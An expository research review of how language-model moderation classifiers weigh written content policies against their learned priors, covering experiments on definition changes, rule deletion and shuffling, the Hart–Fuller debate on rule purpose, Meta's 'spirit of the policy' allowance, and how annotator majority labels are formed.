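Suppose a classifier labels 100 posts under one definition of hate speech and then under a rival definition, and 18 labels change. Paraphrasing the first definition changes 6 labels. Wording alone can therefore account for about 6 of the 18 changes, so about 12 are due to the difference in meaning. This estimate does not identify which posts make up the 12.

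Mamaev and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 on six concepts. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the three models.

| Concept | Labels changed by a rival definition (%) | Labels changed by a paraphrase (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5–47.1 | 5.6–12.0 |
| Assassination | 40.3–53.7 | 11.7–15.2 |
| Terrorism | 22.1–41.1 | 10.9–13.9 |
| Climate contrarianism | 19.9–30.4 | 7.6–11.8 |
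| Fake news | 14.3–61.0 | 4.9–22.2 |
| Hate speech | 2.9–5.0 | 1.4–2.2 |

For every concept and model, switching to a rival definition changed more labels than paraphrasing the original one, so the definitions did affect the labels. Explicit criteria could reverse a label. One text described about a dozen people protesting outside a high school. All three models counted it as a protest under a definition that requires at least three participants and rejected it under one that requires 50, and all three cited the minimum of 50 as the reason.

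The labels that stay the same are harder to interpret. In the worked example, 82 posts kept their labels, but many may be plainly hateful or harmless under both definitions. A low definition sensitivity can mean that the model is following its prior, or only that the two definitions rarely imply different labels for those texts.

Mamaev and colleagues suggest that when definition sensitivity is close to the paraphrase floor, the labels probably depend on the model's own notion of the concept. For hate speech, the difference was only 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points. But the researchers drew the texts for hate speech at random, and no model flagged more than 3.3% of them under any definition. If a model flags 3% of texts under one definition and 1% under another, its labels can differ on at most 4% of the texts. The small difference may therefore reflect a shortage of hateful posts.

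High sensitivity can also mislead. The 61.0% in the table is weak evidence of how the definitions affected individual fake news texts, because Claude Sonnet 5 received texts in batches of up to 50 and tended to give a whole batch the same label. When the researchers resubmitted one batch with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed. The texts were also single sentences without the facts about the publisher that some definitions require.

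The experiment by Mishra and colleagues, which moves definitions to the wrong labels, suggests that models follow definitions less well. Before any fine-tuning, Mistral-7B kept the original label for 55.8% of the news reports about protests and gave the label required by the moved definitions for only 10.8%. On reports of political violence, it did so for 20.9% and 12.9%, and most answers matched neither label, which suggests confusion as well as reliance on the labels' usual meanings. The instruction also requires the model to use familiar words in the wrong sense, which a content policy would rarely do.

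*Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion from similar evidence. Models performed significantly worse when the researchers swapped or corrupted the definitions, and the paper takes this as a sign that models rely heavily on them. The two findings are compatible, because a bad definition can disrupt a model's answers without the model fully adopting it.

### Deleting the violated clause

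A more direct test for moderation is to remove the rule and keep the content. For example, a policy might have rules about weapons, drugs and insults, and an advert for a pistol would break the weapons rule. If the operator deletes that rule, nothing left in the policy forbids the advert, so a classifier that relies on the policy should stop flagging it.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran this test in *LPG* on conversations that violated a policy. They deleted only the violated rules and checked whether the verdict changed to "safe". The verdict changed in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, a small general model, and in 82% when the same model reasoned before answering. It changed in only 36% of cases for DynaGuard-8B, a guard model that accepts custom policies.

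Qwen3-4B without reasoning found few violations even when it had the full policy, with an F1 of 26.9%. Qwen3-4B with reasoning (55.1%) and DynaGuard-8B (56.6%) make the fairer comparison because they were about equally good at finding violations. Of these two, DynaGuard-8B was much less likely to stop flagging content after the rule against it was removed.

Li and colleagues conclude that specialised training has weakened the model's ability to reason about policies. Their test can't establish this, because it compares DynaGuard-8B with Qwen3-4B, which are different models of different sizes. Results from Mishra and colleagues make the explanation more plausible, since their comparison before and after fine-tuning on labelled data showed that it strengthened existing tendencies.

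This test comes closest to showing how a model fills a gap, because removing the rule leaves a policy that doesn't address the conversation. Li and colleagues treat "safe" as the correct answer, which assumes that a policy allows whatever it doesn't prohibit. DynaGuard-8B often behaved as if content the policy didn't address were prohibited, at least when it had learned to flag that content.

Overlap between rules could explain some of these results. After the weapons rule is removed, a model might still flag the pistol advert under a rule against encouraging violence. That would be a strained reading of the rule, though the model's prior might lead it to read the rule that way.

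### Removing or shuffling the whole policy

Li and colleagues also removed the policy entirely. All three models then labelled nearly everything safe, and F1 fell below 6%, whereas a model that simply applied its prior whenever it lacked a rule should have kept flagging the content it had learned to regard as harmful.

The prior's effect depends on what else is in the prompt, which is why the results with one rule missing and with no rules at all seem to conflict. From a policy full of prohibitions, the model infers that it should look for violations, even if one rule is missing. An empty policy gives it no such indication. A category name is enough to restore the expectation, as the 80.3% accuracy with a single word such as "toxic" shows.

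Reordering a list of independent rules doesn't change what they prohibit, so the labels should stay the same. When Li and colleagues reordered the rules, Qwen3-4B gave consistent verdicts in 79.6% of cases without reasoning and 89.1% with it. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. In political coding, He and colleagues found that reversing the order of the codebook's entries changed 21.2% of labels.

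These changes show that a label can depend on where a rule appears in the policy. They don't come from the prior, which is the same whatever the order. Anyone who sees labels change after editing a policy should therefore compare the result with the effect of only reordering the rules, for the same reason that Mamaev and colleagues compare a new definition with a paraphrase.

### Nine models and six borrowed definitions

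The study by Casanova and colleagues is the most detailed test of priors on moderation data. Nine older general models each labelled 1,000 posts from each of five collections. The models include several versions of Llama and Mistral, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-72B. The collections contain tweets, offensive social media posts, game chat, comments on Fox News articles and comments from an online forum.

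The researchers first gave the models only the category's name, which shows roughly how the models would behave relying on their prior alone. They then added the correct definition, four labelled examples, or both. Finally, they replaced the correct definition with one from another source.

The borrowed definitions range from narrow to broad. The narrow ones cover only attacks on people's identity, such as their race, religion or gender, so an ordinary insult is not a violation. The medium ones also include insults, threats and, in one case, profanity. Among the broad ones, the definition of general toxicity covers any "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" likely to drive someone out of a discussion, and the one for gaming includes sarcasm and veiled insults.

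The table's third column shows how many percentage points the share of posts flagged was above or below the true share. The fourth shows how many labels differed from those the model gave when it had only the category name.

| Borrowed definition | Scope | Flagging compared with the true rate | Labels changed (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter hate speech | Narrow | −12.1 | 23.1 | 78.5 |
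| Fox News hate speech | Narrow | −7.2 | 17.5 | 82.6 |
| GameTox toxicity | Medium | +0.5 | 15.4 | 79.6 |
| OLID offensive language | Medium | +5.1 | 10.9 | 81.9 |
| General toxicity | Broad | +8.8 | 9.2 | 81.1 |
| Gaming toxicity | Broad | +13.1 | 13.3 | 76.4 |

As expected, the models flagged fewer posts under narrow definitions and more under broad ones, but 77% to 91% of the labels stayed the same. Casanova and colleagues interpret this stability as the continuing influence of the prior. Some of it must come from posts that have the same label under any definition. The researchers scored all answers against each collection's own labels, so the results don't show how many labels would have changed if a model had followed the borrowed definition exactly.

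The study also reports that one wrong definition, for Fox News hate speech, did slightly better than the correct ones, at 82.6% against 82.0%. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the Fox News comments were among the hardest to label, and the average for the Fox News definition leaves them out, since it was the correct definition for those comments.

The prior's influence is clearer in the models' mistakes. Casanova and colleagues checked how often a fuller prompt corrected the label on posts that a model had mislabelled when given only the category name. Fuller prompts corrected only 34.8% of these errors. They corrected about half of the errors made with moderate confidence, but only 20.8% of those made with more than 90% confidence.

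In a follow-up experiment, researchers gave six of the models examples, then the correct definition, and then asked them to reconsider. After all three steps, the models had corrected 18.7% of a sample of errors, and 8.5% of the confident errors.

These figures probably overstate how hard the models are to correct. The 34.8% includes prompts with borrowed definitions, which can't be expected to correct mistakes reliably. In some of the supposed errors, the model may also have been right and the human label wrong, in which case the model should keep its answer. Even so, adding a definition to the prompt often fails to change a label that the model gives confidently without it.

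The models' stated confidence also doesn't indicate whether the definition was the right one. It averaged between 85% and 91% with every definition, correct or borrowed. An operator who sends only low-confidence labels to a human moderator would therefore miss most cases where the model's prior and the policy disagree.

### Which way priors lean

The evidence suggests that whether a model's priors lean towards flagging depends on the content and the prompt, so raising the threshold would not always correct for them. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, found that models flagged most when given only short descriptions of the labels, whereas the models that Li and colleagues tested flagged almost nothing without a policy.

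A model's priors can also make it under-flag when a policy forbids something few people would call harmful. Qwen3Guard, which missed nearly every violation on DynaBench, is an extreme case. Zhang and colleagues note that DynaBench includes rules such as "Never use emojis," which a guard model would not learn to enforce from training on violence and hate.

So a classifier may flag too much on a history forum that allows photographs of war, and too little on a marketplace that bans links to other shops. This is an inference from separate experiments, none of which compared the two situations with the same model.

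Models also differ from one another. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets with identical definitions of hate speech and offensive language. GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech on average, and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%. Switching from one to the other under the same policy could double or halve an operator's number of flags.

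But each model was consistent with itself. When Reiter and colleagues repeated a run without changing anything, the median agreement was 0.91 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of labels. Repeating a test therefore can't show that a model is following the definition, because a stable prior also produces stable labels.

Some of the variation between models has causes other than their priors. Showing the tweets in groups of six instead of one at a time lowered the share labelled offensive by an average of 5.9 percentage points. Models may also differ in how carefully they read the same definition. In the study by Mamaev and colleagues, Qwen counted 22.4% of the texts as protests and Claude Sonnet 5 counted 54.4% under the same definition, but all three models counted between 5.5% and 9.1% under the strictest definition.

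### Whether reasoning or size weakens the prior

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that a model cannot pass by relying on its learned idea of harm. The test pairs the same image with two policies that require opposite labels, and the model gets credit only if it labels the image correctly under both. For example, a medical education policy may allow a picture of a naked body that a family site's policy forbids.

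A model that gives the image the same label both times scores zero, even if that label is sensible. Guessing at random between the two labels would get both right in about a quarter of the pairs.

| Model | Pairs with both labels right (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 27.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with reasoning | 29.8 |
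| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 72.1 |

Both existing guard models in the table scored below the quarter expected from random guessing, which means that they usually gave an image the same label under both policies. The same is true of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Qwen models. Some failures may come from misreading the image or the policy, but random mistakes alone would not produce scores so far below a quarter.

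Reasoning raised the score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an existing general model, from 18.6% to 29.8%, much as it raised the share of correct changes in the clause-deletion test from 64% to 82%. On a measure that tolerates small errors, GPT-5.5 scored 14.5 percentage points higher at the highest reasoning effort than at low effort when applying the policies that Zhang and colleagues rewrote in fictional vocabulary. Some of that gain may come from better handling of the policies' greater complexity.

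Reasoning does not always help. A study by He and colleagues found that telling small models to think step by step did not improve their classification of political events. GuardReasoner-VL-7B writes out its reasoning but scored only 10.5% in the paired test. Song and colleagues trained two versions of their own 7-billion-parameter model, and in the first stage of training the version that reasoned had an average F1 of 64.0%, against 72.9% for the version that answered directly. A model can use reasoning to compare the content with the policy, but it can also use it to justify the label that its prior favours.

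The evidence on model size is also mixed. In the paired test, Qwen2.5-VL improved steadily from 2.4% with 3 billion parameters to 27.4% with 72 billion. Casanova and colleagues found no steady trend. The 24-billion-parameter Mistral model corrected 44.2% of its errors when it received a fuller prompt, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 corrected only 31.3%. Mistral was also easier to mislead. Under the borrowed Twitter definition, it changed 21.0% of its correct labels to wrong ones, the highest rate of the nine models.

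A model's training data seems to matter more than its size. PolicyShiftGuard-7B scored 72.1%, while the general model that Song and colleagues built it from scored 4.8%. Its training data included pairs with the same image but different policies that reversed the correct label, so the model could not learn to rely on the image alone. CoPE's developers also trained their model to counter its priors. PolicyShiftGuard-7B still did better on the kinds of policy in its training data (F1 of 86.8%) than on new kinds (67.0%).

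### From clear definitions to unclear policies

Most of these experiments give the model a clear instruction that conflicts with its prior, such as a minimum of 50 protesters or a definition that excludes insults unrelated to identity. The experiments therefore measure how strongly a prior can affect the label despite a policy that settles it, but not what happens when the policy leaves the label open. Mishra and colleagues say their results do not establish how models respond to ambiguous wording.

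If a model's prior sometimes overrides a clear rule, it should have at least as much influence when no clear rule opposes it. For example, a model deciding whether pepper spray is a "dangerous weapon" under a policy that doesn't define the term most likely relies on the idea of danger it learned in training.

The argument is weakened because an unclear policy also leaves more room for other influences. The model may infer the drafters' intent, copy the strict tone of the surrounding rules, or react to their order, as the shuffling tests suggest. The empty-policy test also shows that removing guidance does not always make a model fall back on its idea of harm. The clause-deletion test is better evidence because it creates an actual gap, but it covers only three model set-ups and content that clearly broke a rule before the deletion.

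A direct test would start with two models that disagree about whether pepper spray is a "dangerous weapon" when they are given only that phrase. Each model would then label a pepper spray advert twice, first under the weapons policy as written and then under a version that explicitly includes pepper spray. If the models' priors fill the gap, they should still disagree under the vague policy but agree under the precise one. If they already agreed under the vague policy, something in its text or apparent aim would have to explain the agreement. The experiment would need many borderline posts, and paraphrases of both policies to show how much of any change comes from wording alone.

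## The drafter's intent and the policy's purpose

If a model's prior shouldn't decide an unclear case, the obvious alternative is to ask what the drafters wanted. A moderator who hesitates over the review of the chef's knife might say that nobody meant the weapons policy to cover kitchenware. That remark could refer to any of three things:

- The drafter's intent is what the people who wrote the policy actually had in mind. Meeting notes, internal guidance or the drafters' own answers can be evidence of it.
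- The written rationale is a statement of aims that accompanies the rules, such as "This policy exists to keep our community safe".
- The purpose is the aim that a reasonable reader would ascribe to the rule, whether or not the drafters had it in mind.

The drafter's intent and the policy's purpose can support different labels. Suppose the drafters listed knives in the policy only because their courier refuses to carry blades, but wrote a rationale about keeping the community safe. They would want to remove a kitchen knife review that includes a link to buy the knife. A reader who didn't know about the courier would assume that the policy is about violence and leave the review up. The rationale could support either label, since kitchen knives cause accidents but few people buy them to attack anyone.

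A classifier never has direct access to the drafters' thoughts, and it receives a rationale only if the operator includes one. The weapons policy has none, so a classifier would have to infer the policy's purpose from two sentences.

A policy's text can also allow something that its purpose rules out, the reverse of the chef's knife case. A lesson on turning a pipe into a bomb is arguably educational content, which the policy allows, but allowing the lesson would defeat almost any aim the policy could have.

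A reader can use a policy's purpose to choose between readings that the words permit, for instance by taking "knives" to mean knives made as weapons. A reader can also use it to override the text, accepting that the review breaks the rule but leaving it up anyway. Both approaches keep the review up, but overriding the text needs more justification.

### Fuller's argument for purpose

In his account of the park rule, Hart assumed that a word like "vehicle" has a core of plain cases. Lon Fuller challenged this in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, published in 1958 in the same issue of the *Harvard Law Review* as Hart's article. Fuller imagined local patriots who want to mount a truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park. The truck still runs, so it seems as plain a case of a vehicle as any. Yet it is unclear whether a rule meant to keep a park quiet and safe forbids a memorial.

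Fuller concluded that words alone don't make a case easy. An ordinary car seems easy because we already have an idea of what the rule is for, and a car driving through the park is the kind of thing it is meant to stop.

Another of Fuller's examples is a rule against sleeping in a railway station. A passenger waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning nods off while sitting upright. Another man has brought a blanket and pillow and settled on a bench for the night, but is still awake. The text covers the passenger but not the man with the blanket, although the rule was presumably aimed at people like him.

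A defender of Hart can accept that fining the passenger would be wrong and still reject Fuller's conclusion. The passenger was asleep and the truck is a vehicle, so both rules apply as written. We can see that these results are odd only because we understand the words without first consulting the purpose. On this view, the examples show that officials sometimes have good reason to depart from a rule's text, but not that the text has no meaning of its own.

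If Fuller is right, a classifier can't apply even an easy rule without some idea of its purpose, and it must supply one if the operator doesn't. If the defender of Hart is right, a classifier could label the chef's knife review by the rule's text alone and leave exceptions to someone else.

A policy's purpose can help where its text gives no answer. The weapons policy has no rule on body armour, but if the policy aims to prevent injuries, there is no reason to ban it. Pepper spray is harder because an aim of preventing serious injury favours allowing the advert, while an aim of keeping tools for attacking people off the site favours removing it.

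### Objections and replies

The drafters of a policy may not share an intention. Suppose five employees approve the weapons policy. Two want to prevent violence, two want to reassure advertisers, and one hasn't read it closely. None of them has thought about kitchen knives. The drafters therefore had no shared intention for the review, and a moderator who claims to follow their intent must be choosing on some other basis.

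One reply is that people can share a plan while having different motives. All five employees agreed to adopt these words as a rule for users. But that shared intention gives the moderator nothing to go on beyond the words themselves. A more useful reply is to set intent aside and ask what purpose would make sense of the rule. That question can have an answer even when the drafters are divided or unknown. But the reader then partly constructs the purpose, and the real drafters might reject it.

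Another objection is that aims conflict. The weapons policy restricts promotion, presumably for safety, but it also protects education. It sets no limit on either aim, and someone who considered only safety would ignore the educational allowance. Defenders of purpose can answer that conflicting aims still rule out some labels. For example, neither safety nor education gives much reason to remove a review of a kitchen knife. But the two aims support different labels for the gun shop's safety lesson with a discount code, so somebody has to decide how much each one counts.

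Appeals to purpose also give the reader more discretion, because we can describe a rule's aim narrowly or broadly. The ban on promoting knives might exist to prevent stabbings, to prevent violence in general, or to keep users comfortable. Keeping users comfortable might be a reason to remove a war photograph, but preventing stabbings is not. A moderator who dislikes a post can often describe the aim in a way that counts against it.

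Defenders reply that vague wording already gives moderators this freedom, and that a moderator who has to name an aim at least gives others something to dispute. An organisation can also let moderators use purpose only to choose between readings that the words permit, reserve overrides of the wording for senior staff, or allow overrides only in the user's favour.

### Meta's "spirit of the policy" allowance

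Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has a formal procedure for putting a policy's purpose above its text. Each section of Meta's *Community Standards* opens with a "Policy Rationale" that states its aims, followed by specific rules. Under the "spirit of the policy" allowance, Meta may depart from a strict reading of the rules when the rationale and the company's values require a different outcome.

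Only the internal teams that handle escalated cases can grant the allowance. A narrow allowance covers one post, and a scaled allowance covers every post that meets certain criteria. Once an internal team has issued a scaled allowance, ordinary moderators apply it.

In *Sri Lanka pharmaceuticals* (2023), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions and can overturn them, examined a scaled allowance, an exception that covers many similar posts. In April 2022, during a financial crisis that left Sri Lanka unable to pay for imported medicines, a medical trade union asked on Facebook for donations of drugs. Meta's rules prohibit asking for pharmaceutical drugs, but Meta allowed this post and similar ones until November. The Board found that the post broke the rule and that Meta was right to leave it up.

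The case also shows that a single stated aim can support both sides. The rationale for the rule is to encourage safety and deter potentially harmful activities. The shortage of medicines threatened people's safety, but donated drugs can also be dangerous if they are expired or misused. The rationale doesn't rank these two risks, so the Board had to use its own judgement, and it decided that the acute need should prevail.

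The Board accepted that a company moderating at Meta's scale needs a "catch-all" allowance to prevent clear injustices. It objected that users had no way of knowing the allowance existed and that there were no clear criteria for granting or ending one. Meta had issued similar allowances for drug donations in Cuba, Lebanon and Ukraine. The Board recommended that Meta consider a written exception when it repeatedly uses the allowance in the same way.

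Meta has also used the allowance to remove posts. In *Communal Violence in Indian State of Odisha* (2024), the Oversight Board upheld the removal of a video of religious violence, and a majority accepted the removal of all identical videos, regardless of their captions.

The Oversight Board was more critical in *Iranian Make-Up Video for a Child Marriage*. The video showed a beautician preparing a 14-year-old girl for her wedding and advertised the beautician's services. Moderators repeatedly found no violation. Meta's experts then removed the video under the spirit of a policy against human exploitation, reasoning that the policy was also meant to cover support for child marriage.

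The Board agreed with the removal but thought that Meta hadn't needed to use the allowance to override the policy's text. The policy already prohibits content that "facilitates" forced marriage, and the Board held that, given the policy's purpose, facilitating includes providing services.

Meta's internal guidance defined facilitation much more narrowly, as coordinating the transport, transfer or harbouring of victims. That guidance is probably the best evidence of what the drafters had in mind, but the Board rejected it as too narrow. In the Sri Lankan case, by contrast, the Board had relied on Meta's unpublished examples to decide that the appeal for donations did not qualify for the drug rule's exemption, which covers posts that discuss the affordability or accessibility of medicines. The Board may have had good reasons for treating the two cases differently, but the difference supports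 the objection that interpreting a policy by its purpose leaves readers a lot of discretion.

The Board now says that Meta should use the allowance rarely, and even more rarely to remove posts, because users can't adjust their behaviour to an unwritten prohibition. Meta seems to accept part of this reasoning. It did not give the beautician's account a strike, the usual penalty for a violation, because the post had broken only the spirit of the policy.

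In *Donation of Pharmaceutical Drugs to Sri Lanka*, Meta promised in June 2023 to explain the spirit of the policy allowance publicly by the end of that year. Turner (2026) presented Meta's progress report in March 2026 in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, and the appendix still listed the explanation as in progress. In late November 2026, the introduction to the *Community Standards* described an exception for newsworthy posts but did not mention the spirit of the policy.

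A classifier that does the work of ordinary moderators would have no authority to grant such an allowance under Meta's system. But unless its instructions forbid this, it may in effect grant one by reasoning that the weapons policy isn't meant to cover kitchenware.

### Letter and spirit in people and models

Psychologists and legal scholars have tested whether people judge violations by a rule's text or its purpose. One of their examples is a rule against wearing shoes in an apartment, which the owner introduced to keep the floor clean. Four visitors cover the possible combinations:

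| | Defeats the purpose | Respects the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the text | Walks in with dirty boots | Walks in with brand-new shoes |
| Respects the text | Walks in barefoot with very dirty feet | Walks in barefoot with clean feet |

In experiments published in 2023, Flanagan and colleagues found that both a rule's text and its purpose affect whether people judge that it was violated, and that people rely more on the text and less on the purpose when they have longer to think. Breaking the text raised the share of "violation" answers by about 48 percentage points when people had to answer within 4 seconds, and by about 66 points when they had to wait 15 seconds. Defeating the purpose raised it by 39 points under the time limit and by 24 points after the wait.

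A 2024 study by Almeida and colleagues found that language models' answers correlated very highly with people's. But the scenarios were already online, so the models might have learned the answers in training. To rule this out, *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2026) used newly written scenarios that matched the old ones. An early version appeared in March 2025, and the researchers have since extended the study to 13 models.

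In the first experiment, 115 people and four models judged four rules about shoes indoors, dogs in a restaurant, vehicles in a park and shooting wild animals. Each participant saw all four combinations for each rule, in either the old or the new scenarios, and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the person had broken the rule. The researchers ran each model 240 times.

Text and purpose both affected the ratings of people and of every model. Breaking the text raised people's ratings by 3.08 points in the old scenarios and 2.78 in the new ones, a difference the researchers had not expected. All four models also gave the text less weight in the new scenarios. Memorised answers could not easily explain this, because the new scenarios did not exist when the models were trained.

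Models with similar averages can still differ widely in the cases where text and purpose conflict. In a second experiment, the models answered yes or no after being instructed either to answer quickly or to reflect first. The table shows how often two of the models found a violation.

| | Claude 3 Opus (%) | Gemini Pro 1.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the text broken, told to be quick | 89 | 54 |
| Only the text broken, told to reflect | 98 | 70 |
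| Only the purpose defeated, told to be quick | 18 | 46 |
| Only the purpose defeated, told to reflect | 24 | 49 |

Claude 3 Opus mostly followed the rule's literal wording, while Gemini Pro 1.5 was much more divided. If the models treated content policies the way they treated that rule, Claude would usually flag the chef's knife review, and Gemini's label would be much harder to predict.

The main result has held up on newer models. Nunes and colleagues tested Qwen 3, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash with four different system prompts and with the rating scale in both directions. The correlation between a model's average ratings and people's never fell below 0.775, and the median was 0.91.

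The latest experiment covers five reasoning models released by early July 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and gpt-oss-120b, the general model on which OpenAI based gpt-oss-safeguard-120b. All five responded to both text and purpose. For most, reasoning effort made no detectable difference. In Claude Sonnet 5, the effect of breaking the text fell from 79 percentage points at low effort to 69 at high, whereas it grew when people had more time. The model gpt-oss-120b found more violations at low effort than at medium or high.

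The sample scenarios in the experiments state the rule's purpose. Participants learn, for example, that the restaurant bans dogs to prevent noisy interruptions by unruly pets. The results therefore show that models can use a written rationale, at least a short one with a single aim, but not that they can work out the purpose of a policy that doesn't state one, such as the weapons policy.

### Whether a guess at purpose is only the prior

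A sceptic could argue that when a policy has no written rationale, a classifier that appeals to the policy's purpose is just relying on its own prior. The model sees only the policy and the post, so any other information it has about the drafters' aims must come from training, as its prior does. When it reasons that "the policy aims to prevent violence, so pepper spray is covered", it may only be applying its prior about pepper spray.

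A policy's text can reveal something about its purpose, and the argument goes too far if it implies otherwise. Suppose a crossword forum has the single rule "No spoilers", and a user posts the first letter of today's answer. The post is harmless, but a model could still flag it because hints defeat the evident point of the rule. The model would be relying on training to know why people dislike spoilers, just as a human moderator relies on experience. The important thing is whether the model's guess about the purpose depends on what the particular policy contains.

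For the weapons policy, however, the sceptic is largely right. Its two sentences could have been written to prevent violence, reassure advertisers or satisfy a courier. A model that assumes the aim is to prevent violence is probably choosing the most familiar reason for such rules. That guess may usually be right, since most drafters have familiar reasons, but it will be wrong for an operator whose reasons are unusual.

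An experiment on American judges shows that a model's default can be strong even when the model has written guidance about the person it should follow. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, gave ten models the facts of 110 Supreme Court cases in which the Court's opinion and a dissent answered the main question in opposite ways. Without any information about the judge, the models gave the Court's answer 90.9% of the time. They may have remembered some of these answers, because the cases are public.

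The researchers then gave the models a profile of an unnamed judge's legal philosophy, based on the judge's earlier opinions. The models chose the dissent's answer in 40.6% of cases when the judge had written the dissent, and in 17.1% when the judge had written the Court's opinion. This difference suggests that the content of the profile influenced the answers. Even with a dissenter's profile, though, the models usually chose the Court's answer.

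When a policy gives no rationale for a rule, the surrounding rules are the main evidence of its purpose. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compared models' verdicts on a rule shown alone with their verdicts on the same rule within a full set. Depending on the model, the verdicts differed significantly for 64.9% to 78.9% of the rules, and almost all the changes were towards leniency. If the models were inferring each rule's purpose from its neighbours, they should have applied some rules more strictly. The nearly uniform shift looks more like diluted attention, although the other rules may also have given the models legitimate reasons to excuse minor breaches.

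A better test would keep the rule and the post the same and change only the evidence about the drafters' aim. The weapons policy could appear once among rules against threats and praise for attacks, and once among rules against selling batteries, aerosols and other goods that couriers refuse. A model that infers purpose from the text should tend to allow the chef's knife review in the first version and flag it in the second, while a model that relies on its prior should give it the same label both times. The researchers would also need to swap in neighbouring rules that reveal nothing about the aim, to measure how many labels change just because the surrounding text changed.

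That test would show whether a model responds to clues about purpose, but not whether it guesses the drafters' intent correctly. To test that, the drafters would have to label a set of unclear posts before seeing the model's answers. Suppose they label 100 posts, and the model's labels match theirs on 70 when it is given only the category name "dangerous weapons". If the full policy leads the model to correct 20 of the 30 mismatches while keeping 65 of the 70 matches, the policy has helped it infer the drafters' intent. If the model corrects 20 but loses 47 matches, it has changed about two-thirds of its labels in both groups, and the policy hasn't helped.

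Each drafter should label the posts independently. If they disagree about the pepper spray, they have no shared intent on that question for a model to infer.

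## The majority view of annotators

If the drafters disagree about the pepper spray, or nobody can reach them, an operator can ask a larger group and use the most common answer. People who build datasets routinely do this by having several annotators label each post and using the majority label as the reference label, or "ground truth".

The majority view is the label that most members of a stated group would give. The choice of group matters because a site's moderators, its users and the people a post insults may have different majority views.

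Developers may train a classifier on majority labels, which rewards it for giving the majority's answer, and researchers may later score it against majority labels. In both cases, a post that 51 of 100 annotators flagged gets the same label as one that all 100 flagged. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't record which guideline they relied on, so nobody can tell later whether a label came from the policy or from an annotator's own opinion.

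A small panel's vote may also differ from the majority view. Suppose 60% of a site's moderators would flag the pepper spray advert. If three moderators chosen at random vote on it, the chance that at least two flag it is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. The "ground truth" would therefore be the minority's label more than a third of the time. A panel of five would give the majority's label 68% of the time, and a panel of 100 about 97% of the time.

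### Annotators' own views and guidelines

An operator could ask annotators "Do you think this advert promotes a dangerous weapon?" or "Does this advert break the weapons policy?" *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls the first approach descriptive, because it surveys what annotators believe, and the second prescriptive, because it asks them to apply one view that someone else has written down.

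The better approach depends on the purpose. A researcher studying opinions about hate speech needs annotators' own views, while a platform that enforces a policy needs labels that follow the policy. Röttger and colleagues object to datasets built without choosing either approach, because their labels neither show the range of opinion nor consistently reflect one view.

In an experiment to illustrate the difference, 60 annotators were randomly assigned to three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

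| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement (%) | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own view | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.90 | 0.20 |
| Guideline | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.72 | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the guideline group | A short definition | 72.50 | 0.15 |

The kappa values imply that annotators in the first and third groups agreed only slightly more often than the about 67% expected by chance. Detailed guidelines made a large difference to agreement.

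The control group is the most relevant to short policies. Its members were told to apply criteria, but they agreed with each other no more than people giving their own opinions did, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts their members disagreed on. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with little guidance tend to apply their own views. The weapons policy is only two sentences long, so a majority vote on whether an advert breaks it might reflect little more than the annotators' own opinions.

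The experiment used one topic and one set of guidelines. High agreement also doesn't show that the labels were right, because twenty people can all apply a guideline in a way its drafters would reject. Röttger and colleagues also accept that every guideline has gaps, where annotators must use their own judgement. The labels in a dataset can therefore follow the guideline on most posts and still reflect annotators' personal opinions on posts the guideline doesn't settle.

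### Why annotators disagree

Three annotators might allow the pepper spray advert for different reasons, but a vote counts their answers the same way. One skims the advert and thinks the product is a deodorant. Another reads "dangerous" as "deadly". A third understands the policy but believes people should be able to buy pepper spray for self-defence.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of annotator disagreement because each needs a different remedy. Better training and quality checks can reduce mistakes, and redrafting can fix an unclear policy. A difference in values requires deciding how to take account of the competing views.

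Voting works best against careless mistakes. If a post has a correct label and each of three annotators finds it 80% of the time, the majority will be right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. But this assumes the annotators make their mistakes independently. If most of them misread the instructions in the same way, the majority's label will be wrong too.

Oesterling and colleagues found that some annotators made the same mistake in DICES, a 2023 collection of chatbot conversations that people from different demographic groups rated for safety. These annotators flagged conversations because the user said something harmful, even though the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. The researchers found this by training a simple set of rules to imitate each annotator's labels and comparing it with rules that imitate the collection's official labels.

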